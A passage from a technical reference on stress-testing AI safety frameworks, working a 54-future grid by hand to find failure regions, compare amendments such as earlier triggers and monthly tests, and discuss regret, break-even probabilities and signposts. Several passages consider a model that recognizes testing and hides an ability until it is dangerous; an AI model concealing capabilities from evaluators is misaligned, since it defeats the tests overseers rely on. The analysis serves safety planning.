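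An analyst can use these precedents to identify which mechanisms a simulation of a safety framework must contain, but not to set their numerical values. Twenty-eight years of learning about a river do not help to estimate how long an AI company takes to accept a worrying test result, and the patience of Californians in 2020 does not indicate how patient an executive would be.

Threshold policies in these three fields offer no help with a model that recognizes when it is being tested. Observing a drought does not make it milder, so water managers can fix a measurement problem with more gauges or earlier triggers. More tests or earlier thresholds would not work for a model that hides an ability, and no result from these fields shows how much protection a developer would need to have in place beforehand.

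## A small stress test worked through by hand

The timing rule, the definition of joint failure and the search for a failure region can all fit into a test small enough to check with pencil and paper. The framework in this test is an invention for this reference, and no developer has published it. Its trigger is three doublings below the danger level, and the developer tests its models every five months, so B = 3 and E = 5. (The example framework in earlier sections had a trigger only two doublings below the danger level.)

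Four factors vary from one future to the next.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Doubling time, D | 2, 4 or 8 months |
| Measurement gap, G | 0, 1 or 2 doublings |
| Time to build the safeguards, S | 2, 6 or 12 months |
| Conduct when the safeguards are late | The developer waits, or it goes ahead |

Trying every combination gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 futures. The test treats the developer's conduct as an uncertain factor, as a regulator would.

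The doubling times range from below METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months to a little above the seven months in its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The building times are guesses, but the measurement gaps have some basis. If the real ability of Claude Opus 4.5 was at the top of METR's confidence interval, the central estimate understated it by 1.2 doublings on the tasks METR introduced in January 2026 and by 2.1 doublings on its original set.

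### Calculating the outcomes

Suppose capability doubles every four months, tests understate it by one doubling, and the safeguards take six months to build. The warning window is W = (3 − 1) × 4 = 8 months. In the worst case, the alarm sounds five months after the window opens, so the safeguards are ready after 5 + 6 = 11 months, three months after the model reaches the danger level. If the developer waits for them, it loses three months and the future passes. If it goes ahead, a dangerous model is in use without adequate safeguards for those three months and the future fails.

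The window depends only on D and G, so each pair of values covers six futures. The table shows the window for each pair and how many of its six futures end in joint failure.

| | D = 2 months | D = 4 months | D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 6 months; 3 fail | 12 months; 1 fails | 24 months; none fail |
| G = 1 | 4 months; 6 fail | 8 months; 2 fail | 16 months; 1 fails |
| G = 2 | 2 months; 6 fail | 4 months; 6 fail | 8 months; 2 fail |

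The framework fails in 27 of the 54 futures. In 18 of these, the window is shorter than five months, so the alarm comes late and waiting cannot prevent the failure. Waiting still limits the exposure to 1 or 3 months, compared with 3 to 15 months for a developer that goes ahead regardless.

In the other nine failures, the alarm comes in time but the safeguards are late, and the developer releases the model anyway. Waiting for the safeguards would avoid all nine failures, but the delays would range from one month to eleven. Only two of the nine delays are shorter than six weeks, the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. If the developer waited at most six weeks, seven of these futures would still fail, for a total of 34 failures.

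### Why multiplying the failure rates gives the wrong answer

A manager could try to estimate the number of failures without running the futures. The safeguards are late in 36 of the 54 futures, or two thirds, and the developer refuses to wait in half of the 54. Treating the two protections as independent gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or 18 failures, but running the futures gives 27.

In all nine missing failures, the developer was willing to wait but the alarm came too late. The estimate assumes that a promise to wait will work, but the developer can only keep it if the alarm comes in time, and that depends on the same window as the safeguards. If late alarms and late safeguards were unrelated, they would occur together in 12 futures. In the grid they occur together in 18, because any window too short for the alarm is also too short for the safeguards.

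A more careful manager would count the pause as failing in 36 futures: the 27 in which the developer refuses to wait and the nine in which it would have waited but learns too late. Multiplying 2/3 by 2/3 gives 24 failures, which is closer but still three too few. The short window accounts for the other three because it delays the safeguards in the same futures where it makes the pause fail.

### Searching for the failure region

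The search works like PRIM, but each factor has only three values, so the smallest possible cut removes a whole value, or a third of the futures. Each step drops the one value whose removal leaves the highest density. If two cuts tie, the search takes the smaller one because it discards fewer futures.

At the start, the density is 27/54, or 50 percent. Only four cuts raise it.

| Value dropped | Futures left | Failures left | Density |
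|---|---|---|---|
| D = 8 | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Developer waits | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| G = 0 | 36 | 23 | 64% |
| S = 2 | 36 | 20 | 56% |

Two cuts tie at a density of 67 percent. Dropping the eight-month doubling time removes 18 futures and dropping the developers that wait removes 27, so we make the smaller cut and drop the eight-month value. The correction that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested, which divides the gain in density by the number of futures removed, leads to the same choice.

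At the next step, three cuts tie at a failure rate of 83 percent. Dropping G = 0 leaves 20 failures in 24 futures, while dropping either D = 4 or the developers that wait leaves 15 in 18. Dropping G = 0 removes the fewest futures. The search then runs as follows.

| Region | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 54 | 27 | 100% | 50% |
| D is 4 or less | 36 | 24 | 89% | 67% |
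| D is 4 or less, G is 1 or more | 24 | 20 | 74% | 83% |
| D is 2, G is 1 or more | 12 | 12 | 44% | 100% |

The third row is the best compromise. It shows that the framework tends to fail when capability doubles in four months or less and tests understate capability by at least one doubling. After the last cut, every future in the region is a failure, but the region leaves out more than half of all failures.

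The tie rule cannot settle that last cut anyway, because dropping G = 1 instead of D = 4 removes the same number of futures and also leaves 12 failures in 12 futures. The region would then be "D is 4 or less and G is 2." Software can handle such ties differently. The EMA Workbench tutorial reports small differences from Bryant and Lempert's original biofuel results, partly for this reason. Those differences did not affect the conclusions from 882 runs, but with only 54 runs they can change the description of the region that a manager reads.

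The two competing regions overlap. Together they contain exactly the 18 futures with a late alarm, which form an L shape in the table of windows, so no single box can contain them all without including others. The limit "W is less than five months" contains exactly these 18 futures, all failures, for a coverage of 67 percent. "W is six months or less" contains 21 failures in 24 futures, for a coverage of 78 percent and a density of 88 percent, both higher than those of the same-sized region from the search. The analyst would still have to translate a limit on W back into doubling times and gaps.

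### Changing the definition of failure

Eight of the 27 failures last exactly one month. If an analyst counts only the longer ones, 19 remain, and the search takes a different path. The highest density now comes from first dropping the futures in which the developer waits, which leaves 16 failures in 27 futures, or 59 percent. Dropping D = 8 next leaves 14 failures in 18 futures. This region, where the developer goes ahead and capability doubles in four months or less, covers 74 percent of the 19 failures with a density of 78 percent.

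The description now includes the developer's conduct instead of the measurement gap. Late alarms cause many failures, but a developer that stops when the alarm sounds keeps most of them short. A regulator that can tolerate a month of exposure should therefore worry most about whether the developer will stop, while one that can't tolerate any should worry about the tests. The short doubling time appears in both descriptions, so that part of the result is more robust than the rest.

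### The failures left over

When all 27 failures are counted again, the main region misses seven. To describe them, the analyst removes the region's 24 futures and searches the other 30. The developer does not wait in any of the seven, so the search can drop every future in which the developer waits without losing a failure. This leaves 15 futures, seven of which fail. The search then scores each further cut by the density gained per future removed, and drops the two-month and six-month building times. Four of the remaining five futures fail.

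The second failure region is therefore "the developer goes ahead, and the safeguards take a year to build." The exception is the future with an eight-month doubling time and accurate tests, where a 24-month window is long enough even for these safeguards. A search that considered only density would have dropped the eight-month doubling time instead, since that leaves four failures in six futures.

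The two regions together contain 24 of the 27 failures in 29 futures. An analyst can read the other three individually:

- With a two-month doubling time and accurate tests, the window is six months. Safeguards that take two months to build are one month late.
- In the same conditions, safeguards that take six months are five months late.
- With an eight-month doubling time and tests that understate capability by two doublings, the window is eight months, and safeguards that take six months are three months late.

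In each of them the alarm sounds in time and the developer ignores the delay. Nothing about them calls for a third region.

### Putting METR's doubling time into the formula

The grid doesn't include the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, but the formula works for any value.

| Measurement gap | Window at D = 3.6 | Time left for safeguards after the alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
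| G = 0 | 10.8 months | 5.8 months | Six-month safeguards are about six days late |
| G = 1 | 7.2 months | 2.2 months | Two-month safeguards are ready with about six days to spare |
| G = 2 | 3.6 months | None | The alarm is 1.4 months late |

At this doubling time, 10 of the 18 combinations of the other factors fail. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, only three do. A developer that chose its trigger and test schedule then could have found the framework fairly safe, but the same framework would look much weaker in late 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already reported that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20 percent faster than over the whole period it covered, which implies a doubling time of nearly six months. Four of the 18 combinations fail at that speed.

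These figures assume that a test gives its result immediately. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR makes about a thousand runs, and people then check those in which the model may have cheated. This delay would not change the result for the 54 futures, because any interval longer than four months and up to six months produces the same 27 failures. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-week evaluation takes longer than the six spare days in the middle row of the table, and the number of failures rises from 10 to 11. Tests for biological or cyber dangers may well take longer than METR's.

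### Why 27 of 54 is not a probability

The 50 percent share of failures depends on which values the grid contains. Adding a doubling time of 12 months would add 18 futures, only one of them a failure, and lower the share to 39 percent without any change to the framework.

Two forecasters can also weight the same futures differently. One might give the 2, 4 and 8 month doubling times probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, while the other gives them 50, 40 and 10 percent. Both treat the other factors as evenly split.

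| | Slow forecaster | Fast forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of joint failure | 33% | 63% |
| Coverage of the main region | 60% | 81% |
| Density of the main region | 75% | 85% |

The forecasters disagree about all three figures, but they agree about which futures fail and about the boundaries the formula implies. The alarm is late if the doubling time is below 1.7 months with accurate tests, below 2.5 months with a gap of one doubling, or below 5 months with a gap of two doublings.

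Both forecasters also assume that the developer is equally likely to wait or go ahead at every doubling time. If competition makes short doubling times and impatient developers occur together, both estimates of the chance of failure are too low.

### What the model leaves out

**A changing pace.** D is constant within each future. If each doubling after the trigger took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from the listed value, three more futures would fail, for a total of 30, and the developer goes ahead in all three. A sudden doubling of the pace, like the one Mowshowitz reports at Anthropic, would matter more, because cutting D from eight months to four raises the number of failures from three to nine.

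**Tests that miss by varying amounts.** A fixed gap means that a test always notices the trigger once the model is G doublings past it, and never before. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a more realistic treatment. Their tests form a scale of increasing danger, and the estimate is the highest level at which a test finds the capability. The result is a lower bound on the real ability, because a model always fails tests above its true level. A test may also miss an ability the model does have, at a rate that depends on how sensitive the tests are at that level. If sensitivity is a constant r per doubling, the chance that a round of tests notices the trigger when the model is x doublings past it is

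1 − e^(−r × x)

With r = 1, the estimate lags behind the model by one doubling on average, which corresponds to G = 1. Suppose capability doubles every four months and a round of tests happens just before the model reaches the trigger. The next two rounds come in months 5 and 10, when the model is 1.25 and 2.5 doublings past the trigger, and the model reaches the danger level in month 12. With a fixed gap of one doubling, the round in month 5 always raises the alarm. Under the formula, that round misses 29 percent of the time. If the round in month 10 catches more only because the model is further past the trigger, 8 percent of cases get past both rounds and the alarm comes too late. If the rounds err independently, this happens in about 2 percent of cases. In the 54-future model, this alarm is always on time.

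Bova and colleagues also attribute poor detection partly to competition between developers, which can stop them from building good tests or acting on the results. The grid treats the size of the gap and the willingness to wait as unrelated, so it leaves out this connection.

**Tests that overstate or miss capability.** The grid leaves out negative gaps, which occur when tests overstate capability, although Naam's figures suggest some exist. A row with G = −1 would have windows of 8, 16 and 32 months, and only three of its 18 futures would fail. The alarm would also sound a doubling earlier than intended, but the model includes no penalty for that. If an AI model hides an ability until it reaches the danger level, the gap is three doublings and the window is zero. All 18 futures in that row fail, whatever the doubling time, the building time or the developer's intentions.

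The model treats every doubling as an equal step toward the danger level, which Fithian found to be false for part of METR's scale. METR also warns that the task set it was using in May 2026 gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. If tests become less informative as models approach the danger level, the gap G grows during the window, possibly from 0 to 2.

Several other omissions have no simple place in the formula:

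- There is one capability and one set of safeguards, so dangerous combinations never appear.
- Safeguards work perfectly once they are ready.
- Thieves do not steal the weights, rivals do not publish theirs, and governments do not intervene.
- The developer does not work faster, interpret tests more generously or postpone a round of tests because the trigger is close.
- Delay costs nothing.

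## Revising a framework in the light of its failures

The invented framework fails mostly when capability doubles in four months or less and tests understate it by at least one doubling. The developer can amend the framework, keep it and watch for signs that such a future is arriving, or accept the risk. If the developer amends it, the analyst has to rerun all the futures, because a change that prevents some failures can cause others or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

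### Five amendments

Four of these amendments change one thing in the 54-future model, and the fifth combines two changes.

- Faster building: the developer halves every building time, to one, three or six months.
- Binding delay: a law or contract forces the developer to wait for its safeguards once the alarm has sounded.
- Monthly tests: the developer tests every month instead of every five months.
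- Earlier trigger: the trigger sits five doublings below the danger level instead of three.
- Monthly tests and the earlier trigger together.

The table shows the number of failures in the whole grid and among the 18 futures with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Safeguards that are ready exactly when the model reaches the danger level count as in time. The last column covers a slow future, where capability doubles every eight months, tests are accurate and the safeguards take two months to build. It shows the drawback of finishing safeguards early, measured as the number of months they stand idle before anyone needs them.

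| Version | Joint failures (of 54) | Failures at 3.6 months (of 18) | Idle months in the slow future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Faster building | 22 | 9 | 18 |
| Binding delay | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Monthly tests | 12 | 4 | 21 |
| Earlier trigger | 9 | 3 | 33 |
| Monthly tests and earlier trigger | 5 | 1 | 37 |

Building safeguards faster prevents only five failures because 18 of the original failures come from a late alarm, which no building speed can make up for. In three of those five futures, the safeguards are ready on the same day the model becomes dangerous, so a one-day delay would bring the number of failures back up to 25. Binding delay prevents the nine failures in which the developer ignored a timely alarm, but none of the others.

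Monthly tests and the earlier trigger both make every alarm timely. Monthly tests give the developer four extra months at any speed of progress. Moving the trigger two doublings earlier gives four extra months if capability doubles every two months, but 16 if it doubles every eight. The earlier trigger is so burdensome in the slow future because it gives the developer the most extra time when it needs it least.

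Monthly tests require the developer to run five times as many rounds, a burden that is partly hidden. Frequent rounds may also be rushed, which is why Anthropic lengthened its own interval. If rushing made monthly tests understate capability by one more doubling in every future, 27 futures would fail, the same number as before the amendment.

A second search shows that in all five futures that still fail after the combined amendment, the developer goes ahead without its safeguards. Four have a two-month doubling time, and four have safeguards that take a year to build. Building safeguards faster was the weakest amendment at first, but it would now cut the failures from five to one. An analyst who tried each amendment only once, on the original framework, would have rejected faster building.

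Combining binding delay with monthly tests removes every failure from the grid. But the developer would have to hold its model back in 24 of the 54 futures, for up to 11 months, compared with Anthropic's six-week delay. And if a model hides an ability until it reaches the danger level, every version of the framework in the table fails, and only safeguards already running before any alarm would help.

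### Share of futures survived, and regret

The simplest way to compare the versions is by the share of tested futures in which each one meets its pass mark. The original framework does so in 50 percent of them and the combined amendment in 91 percent. Regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan on the list in the same future, also accounts for the size of the shortfall, and analysts often judge a plan by its largest regret.

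The two measures can rank the same plans differently. Suppose a month of idle safeguards counts as a loss of one unit, a month of unsafe use counts as a loss of two, and delay counts as no loss.

| | Monthly tests | Earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Futures survived | 42 of 54 | 45 of 54 |
| Largest regret, if an unsafe month costs 2 units | 8 | 12 |
| Largest regret, if an unsafe month costs 10 units | 43 | 12 |

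The earlier trigger survives more futures, but if an unsafe month counts as two units, it has the larger regret, because its safeguards are idle for 12 extra months when progress is slow. Above three units, the other amendment has the larger regret. Most people would put the figure far higher for a model that can help make a weapon, so the disagreement is easy to settle here. Regret also depends on which plans are compared. Adding the original framework raises the switching point from three units to four, although neither amendment has changed.

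In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain when robustness measures disagree about which plan is better. If one plan does better than another in every future, any sensible measure will rank it higher. Measures can disagree when each plan does better in some futures and the measures treat the futures differently, for instance because one uses only the worst future. They recommend counting the futures in which a plan survives where there is a hard constraint, such as a city that must not run out of water, and using regret where the concern is spending too much on something that turns out not to be needed. A safety framework raises both concerns. A developer could first set a minimum share of futures that any version must survive, and then use regret over idle months and delays to choose among the versions that pass.

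### Acting on a region without a probability

The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't show how probable a failure region is, and the share of futures in which the framework fails can't be used as that probability. A manager who learns that the framework fails under fast growth and poor tests still doesn't know whether to spend money on fixing it.

The ranking of the amendments depends little on the weights. The slow and fast forecasters of the previous section put the chance of failure under the original framework at 33 and 63 percent, respectively. With the earlier trigger they would put it at 7 and 24 percent, and with both changes at 4 and 13 percent. Although their estimates differ, they rank all six versions in the same order. This ranking does not show whether even the best amendment is worth its drawbacks.

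For that, an analyst can calculate how likely the region would have to be. Suppose an amendment costs c whatever happens and prevents a loss L throughout the region. If the region has probability p, the amendment saves p × L on average, so it is worth adopting if

p > c / L

If the cost is one twentieth of the loss, the break-even probability is 5 percent. The manager then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 5 percent.

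Few amendments work throughout a region. The invented framework's main region contains 24 futures, 20 of which fail. With the earlier trigger, seven still fail, so the trigger prevents a loss in 13 of 24 futures, or 54 percent. If those futures are weighted equally, the break-even probability rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, applied this reasoning to the Port of Los Angeles. The port could protect a container terminal against extreme sea levels when it next upgraded the terminal, adding 1 percent to the cost. The researchers simulated 500 futures, varying how much and how soon melting ice might speed up the rise, how variable hourly sea levels might become, how long the terminal would last and how much flooding the port would tolerate. The protection paid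 for itself in 173 of them.

Scenario discovery found a region defined by three conditions: an early and rapid acceleration in sea-level rise, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and markedly more variable sea levels. The region contained 109 of the 173 futures and only four others, for a coverage of 63 percent and a density of 96 percent. Sriver and colleagues calculated a break-even probability of 7 percent from the average savings inside the region and the average losses outside it.

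The researchers looked at the evidence on likelihood only after this. Two sets of projections with different upper limits and shapes put the chance of the first condition at 14 and 16 percent. For the chance of all three conditions holding to reach 7 percent, the other two would each need a chance of about two in three. The port had no experience of terminals lasting that long, and the required change in sea levels was at the high end of the evidence, so the port could reasonably decline to pay. A conventional analysis, with a probability for every factor, led to similar advice, but the researchers had to assume a distribution for the amount of flooding the port would tolerate, without evidence for one.

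A developer that declines to amend its framework for this kind of reason accepts the risk. It should write down the break-even probability and its evidence that the region's probability is lower, so that somebody can reopen the decision when the evidence changes.

### When people disagree about the loss

For the port, a wrong decision meant upgrading earlier than planned, and an accountant can price that. The loss L from a dangerous model in use without safeguards is far more contested. Somebody who thinks most such lapses would pass without harm might put L at twice the cost of the amendment, which makes the break-even probability 50 percent. Somebody who fears a pandemic might put it at a thousand times the cost, which makes the break-even probability 0.1 percent. Even if both give the region a 10 percent chance, only the second would choose to amend the framework.

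The calculation narrows the argument because only the product of p and L matters. Suppose one manager gives the region a 30 percent chance and puts the loss at ten times the cost of the amendment, while another gives it a 2 percent chance and puts the loss at 500 times the cost. Both should adopt the amendment despite disagreeing about both numbers, since its expected saving is three times its cost by the first estimate and ten times by the second. A third manager who accepts the first one's loss but gives the region only a 5 percent chance should refuse. When managers fall on both sides of the break-even point, they can use the rule to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it.

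Lempert, in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, suggests including a wide range of ethical and factual views from the start, finding out which combinations change the ranking of the options, and looking for actions that do well across many of them. The analyst would add L to the uncertain factors and search over it like any other. Sometimes a contested value turns out to have little effect on the decision. At the Port of Los Angeles, the tolerable chance of flooding, which future managers would have to judge, ranged from 5 to 50 percent a year and had little effect on whether the protection paid for itself.

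The rule becomes less useful when losses are extreme. If L includes human extinction, the break-even probability is close to zero, so almost any amendment with some chance of helping passes. The opposite policy also passes for anyone who believes that pausing would hand the lead to a careless rival and slightly raise the chance of extinction. People with such views will get more from a fixed limit, such as a set of futures that every framework must survive, than from a ratio.

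### Methods that do assign probabilities

Other researchers would rather estimate the probabilities and losses directly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and does not measure risk. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet under specified conditions, however unlikely. Failure regions could help set such requirements for AI. A regulator might demand, for example, that a framework hold at a doubling time of three months and a gap of one doubling.

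For the probabilistic part, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a danger such as cybercrime into representative attacks. For each attack, they estimate how many people attempt it, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty, and a simulation combines the estimates into a range of yearly damage.

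This could provide the L that a stress test lacks. Suppose such a model puts the extra damage from an unprotected AI system at $1 billion a year. Five months of unsafe use would then cost about $417 million, and a $20 million amendment that prevents it would break even if the chance of it happening were about 5 percent. But a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues also expect the method to understate risk when rare events cause most of the damage. Their simulations cover a single year and do not represent whether safeguards still under construction keep up with growing capability.

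They also assume that the tests are accurate. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model hides it, every estimate is too low for the same reason. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a shortfall, once included, would matter more than any other number in the risk model. A stress test varies this shortfall, the measurement gap G, from the start.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with dangers that nobody has thought of or can assign a probability to. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. A US terrorism insurance program already does something similar. It once gave insurers the street corner, explosive and wind direction for an imaginary radioactive car bomb attack in Atlanta and asked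 them to estimate their losses.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the vividness of a story does not determine its estimated probability. They concede that this fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. One inflated estimate could then persuade a regulator to delay or ban a technology, especially in the early rounds. They also note that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened. They support the method with a mathematical model of how the estimates would improve, rather than a trial.

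*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a method for AI systems that have no failure records. The analyst starts with the records of a similar process, adds a small probability of an extreme failure, and updates the result as real data arrive. To combine several stages of a process, Perrier uses copulas, formulas that join separate distributions and let the analyst set how strongly they vary together. His example is a delivery business that uses AI in its warehouse. In a safety framework, the method would be most useful for estimating the building time S, because companies have records of past security projects, whereas no similar process exists for a model that conceals what it can do.

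| Method | What it needs | What it could add to a stress test | What a stress test could add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk modeling (Murray and colleagues) | Expert estimates for each step of an attack, a baseline without AI, benchmark scores | The size of the loss | The timing of safeguards and the effect of misleading tests |
| Dark speculation (Carpenter and colleagues) | Writers, and separate underwriters | Dangers missing from the program | The point at which a story's outcome changes |
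| Statistical scenario modeling (Perrier) | Data from AI or from a similar process | Realistic building times and links between factors | Futures for which no similar data exist |

The methods could therefore work in sequence, with stories to fill out the program, a stress test to find the regions, and risk models to estimate the risk in each. The order also matters for trust. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust when the future is deeply uncertain. If probabilities are estimated last, errors in them don't affect the regions.

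### Signposts

A developer can track the conditions that define a failure region, as the Colorado River planners tracked reservoir levels and recent flows. For the invented framework, these conditions are the doubling time and the measurement gap.

A developer can estimate the doubling time from successive test results long before its models come near the trigger. In the five months between rounds, capability grows by 1.25 doublings if it doubles every four months and by 0.625 if it doubles every eight. Changing only the testing software shifted METR's score for GPT-4o by about as much as the difference between these two figures, so a single interval cannot reliably distinguish the two speeds. Two or three intervals can, which is a reason to start measuring early.

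The gap is harder to observe because nobody knows the model's true ability. But if a skilled team with better software gets a result one doubling above the routine test, the routine test understates capability by at least that much. If the two results agree, that is weaker evidence about the gap, since a model that hides an ability would hide it in both tests.

After each round, the developer can combine these readings into the framework's remaining slack:

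slack = (B − G) × D − E − S

If the doubling time is five months, readings are up to five months apart, the tests disagree by half a doubling and the safeguards take six months, the slack is 2.5 × 5 − 5 − 6 = 1.5 months. The slack reaches zero if the doubling time falls to 4.4 months. A developer that waited until then would act too late, because its next reading might be five months away. If it reviews the framework as soon as the slack falls below five months, the review starts when the doubling time reaches 6.4 months.

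Signposts can also reduce the idle time that an amendment adds. Suppose the developer adopts monthly tests and the earlier trigger only if it observes a doubling time of four months or less. Eight of the 54 futures then fail, compared with five if it adopts both changes immediately, but the idle time in the slow future stays at 17 months instead of rising to 37. This works only if the developer recognizes the faster pace before its model has passed the new, earlier trigger.

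### A registry for responses

A signpost is of little use unless people have decided in advance how to respond to it. Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the thresholds at which they would act, their planned responses and the resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the filings to find gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would be used to update the list of scenarios. Some filings could stay confidential.

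Failure regions would make good scenarios for such a registry because they specify conditions precisely. The panel could ask every developer what it would do if capability doubled every three months, a retest found a gap of one doubling and its safeguards were still a year away. The answers would also improve the stress test. The 54 futures rely on an assumption about whether a developer waits, and a filed commitment would be better evidence for that assumption than a modeler's guess, particularly if breaking the commitment were expensive. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its own trigger is met, and rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

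Developers have reasons to resist written triggers, which limit managers' discretion and reveal what the company is willing to trade for safety. Vagueness also helps developers negotiate with regulators and competitors. A company bears the full burden of its own caution, while most of the benefit goes to others. A badly placed trigger can cause repeated false alarms, which reduce its credibility and create pressure to relax it. Monitoring indicators requires staff and money every year, and Mengesha expects neglected systems to turn into occasional check-ins that warn nobody.

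He thinks a registry could start without a global agreement, with one country, one group of companies, or one pair of governments, as long as their procedures are compatible. Nobody could guarantee compliance, but he argues that even partial filings would reduce uncertainty about what others will do.

### Passing the test without becoming safer

Mengesha also warns that people may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, that organizations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that companies may press for a narrow list of scenarios. A stress test has the same weaknesses, and a developer that runs its own test can exploit them without changing its framework.

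The easiest way to lower a framework's reported failure rate is to change which futures are tested. After the combined amendment, the framework fails in five of the 54 futures, or 9 percent. If the developer then drops the two-month doubling time as unrealistic, it fails in one of the remaining 36, and the developer can report a failure rate of 3 percent. Scoring conventions can matter as much as the ranges tested. Faster building prevents failure in five futures, but three of those count as successes only because safeguards finished on the last day are treated as in time.

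Tuning can also happen in good faith. An analyst who keeps adjusting a framework until it survives a particular set of futures will fit it to those futures, and it will look better on them than it would on a new set. To check for this, the analyst can set aside some futures in advance, or have somebody else draw them, and run only the final version on them. These futures should have values between and beyond those of the original grid. Carpenter and colleagues' division of labor also applies here, because the people who choose the futures should have no stake in the framework.

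New futures generated by the same program still contain the program's mistakes. Murray and colleagues plan to record predictions before running experiments on how much AI helps attackers, so that others can see whether their model is wrong. A developer could do the same with parts of a stress test by publishing its predictions for the doubling time, the largest gap a retest will find, and the date by which it will finish its next safeguard. If the safeguard takes twice as long as predicted, outsiders can rerun the program with the longer time and see in how many more futures the framework fails.
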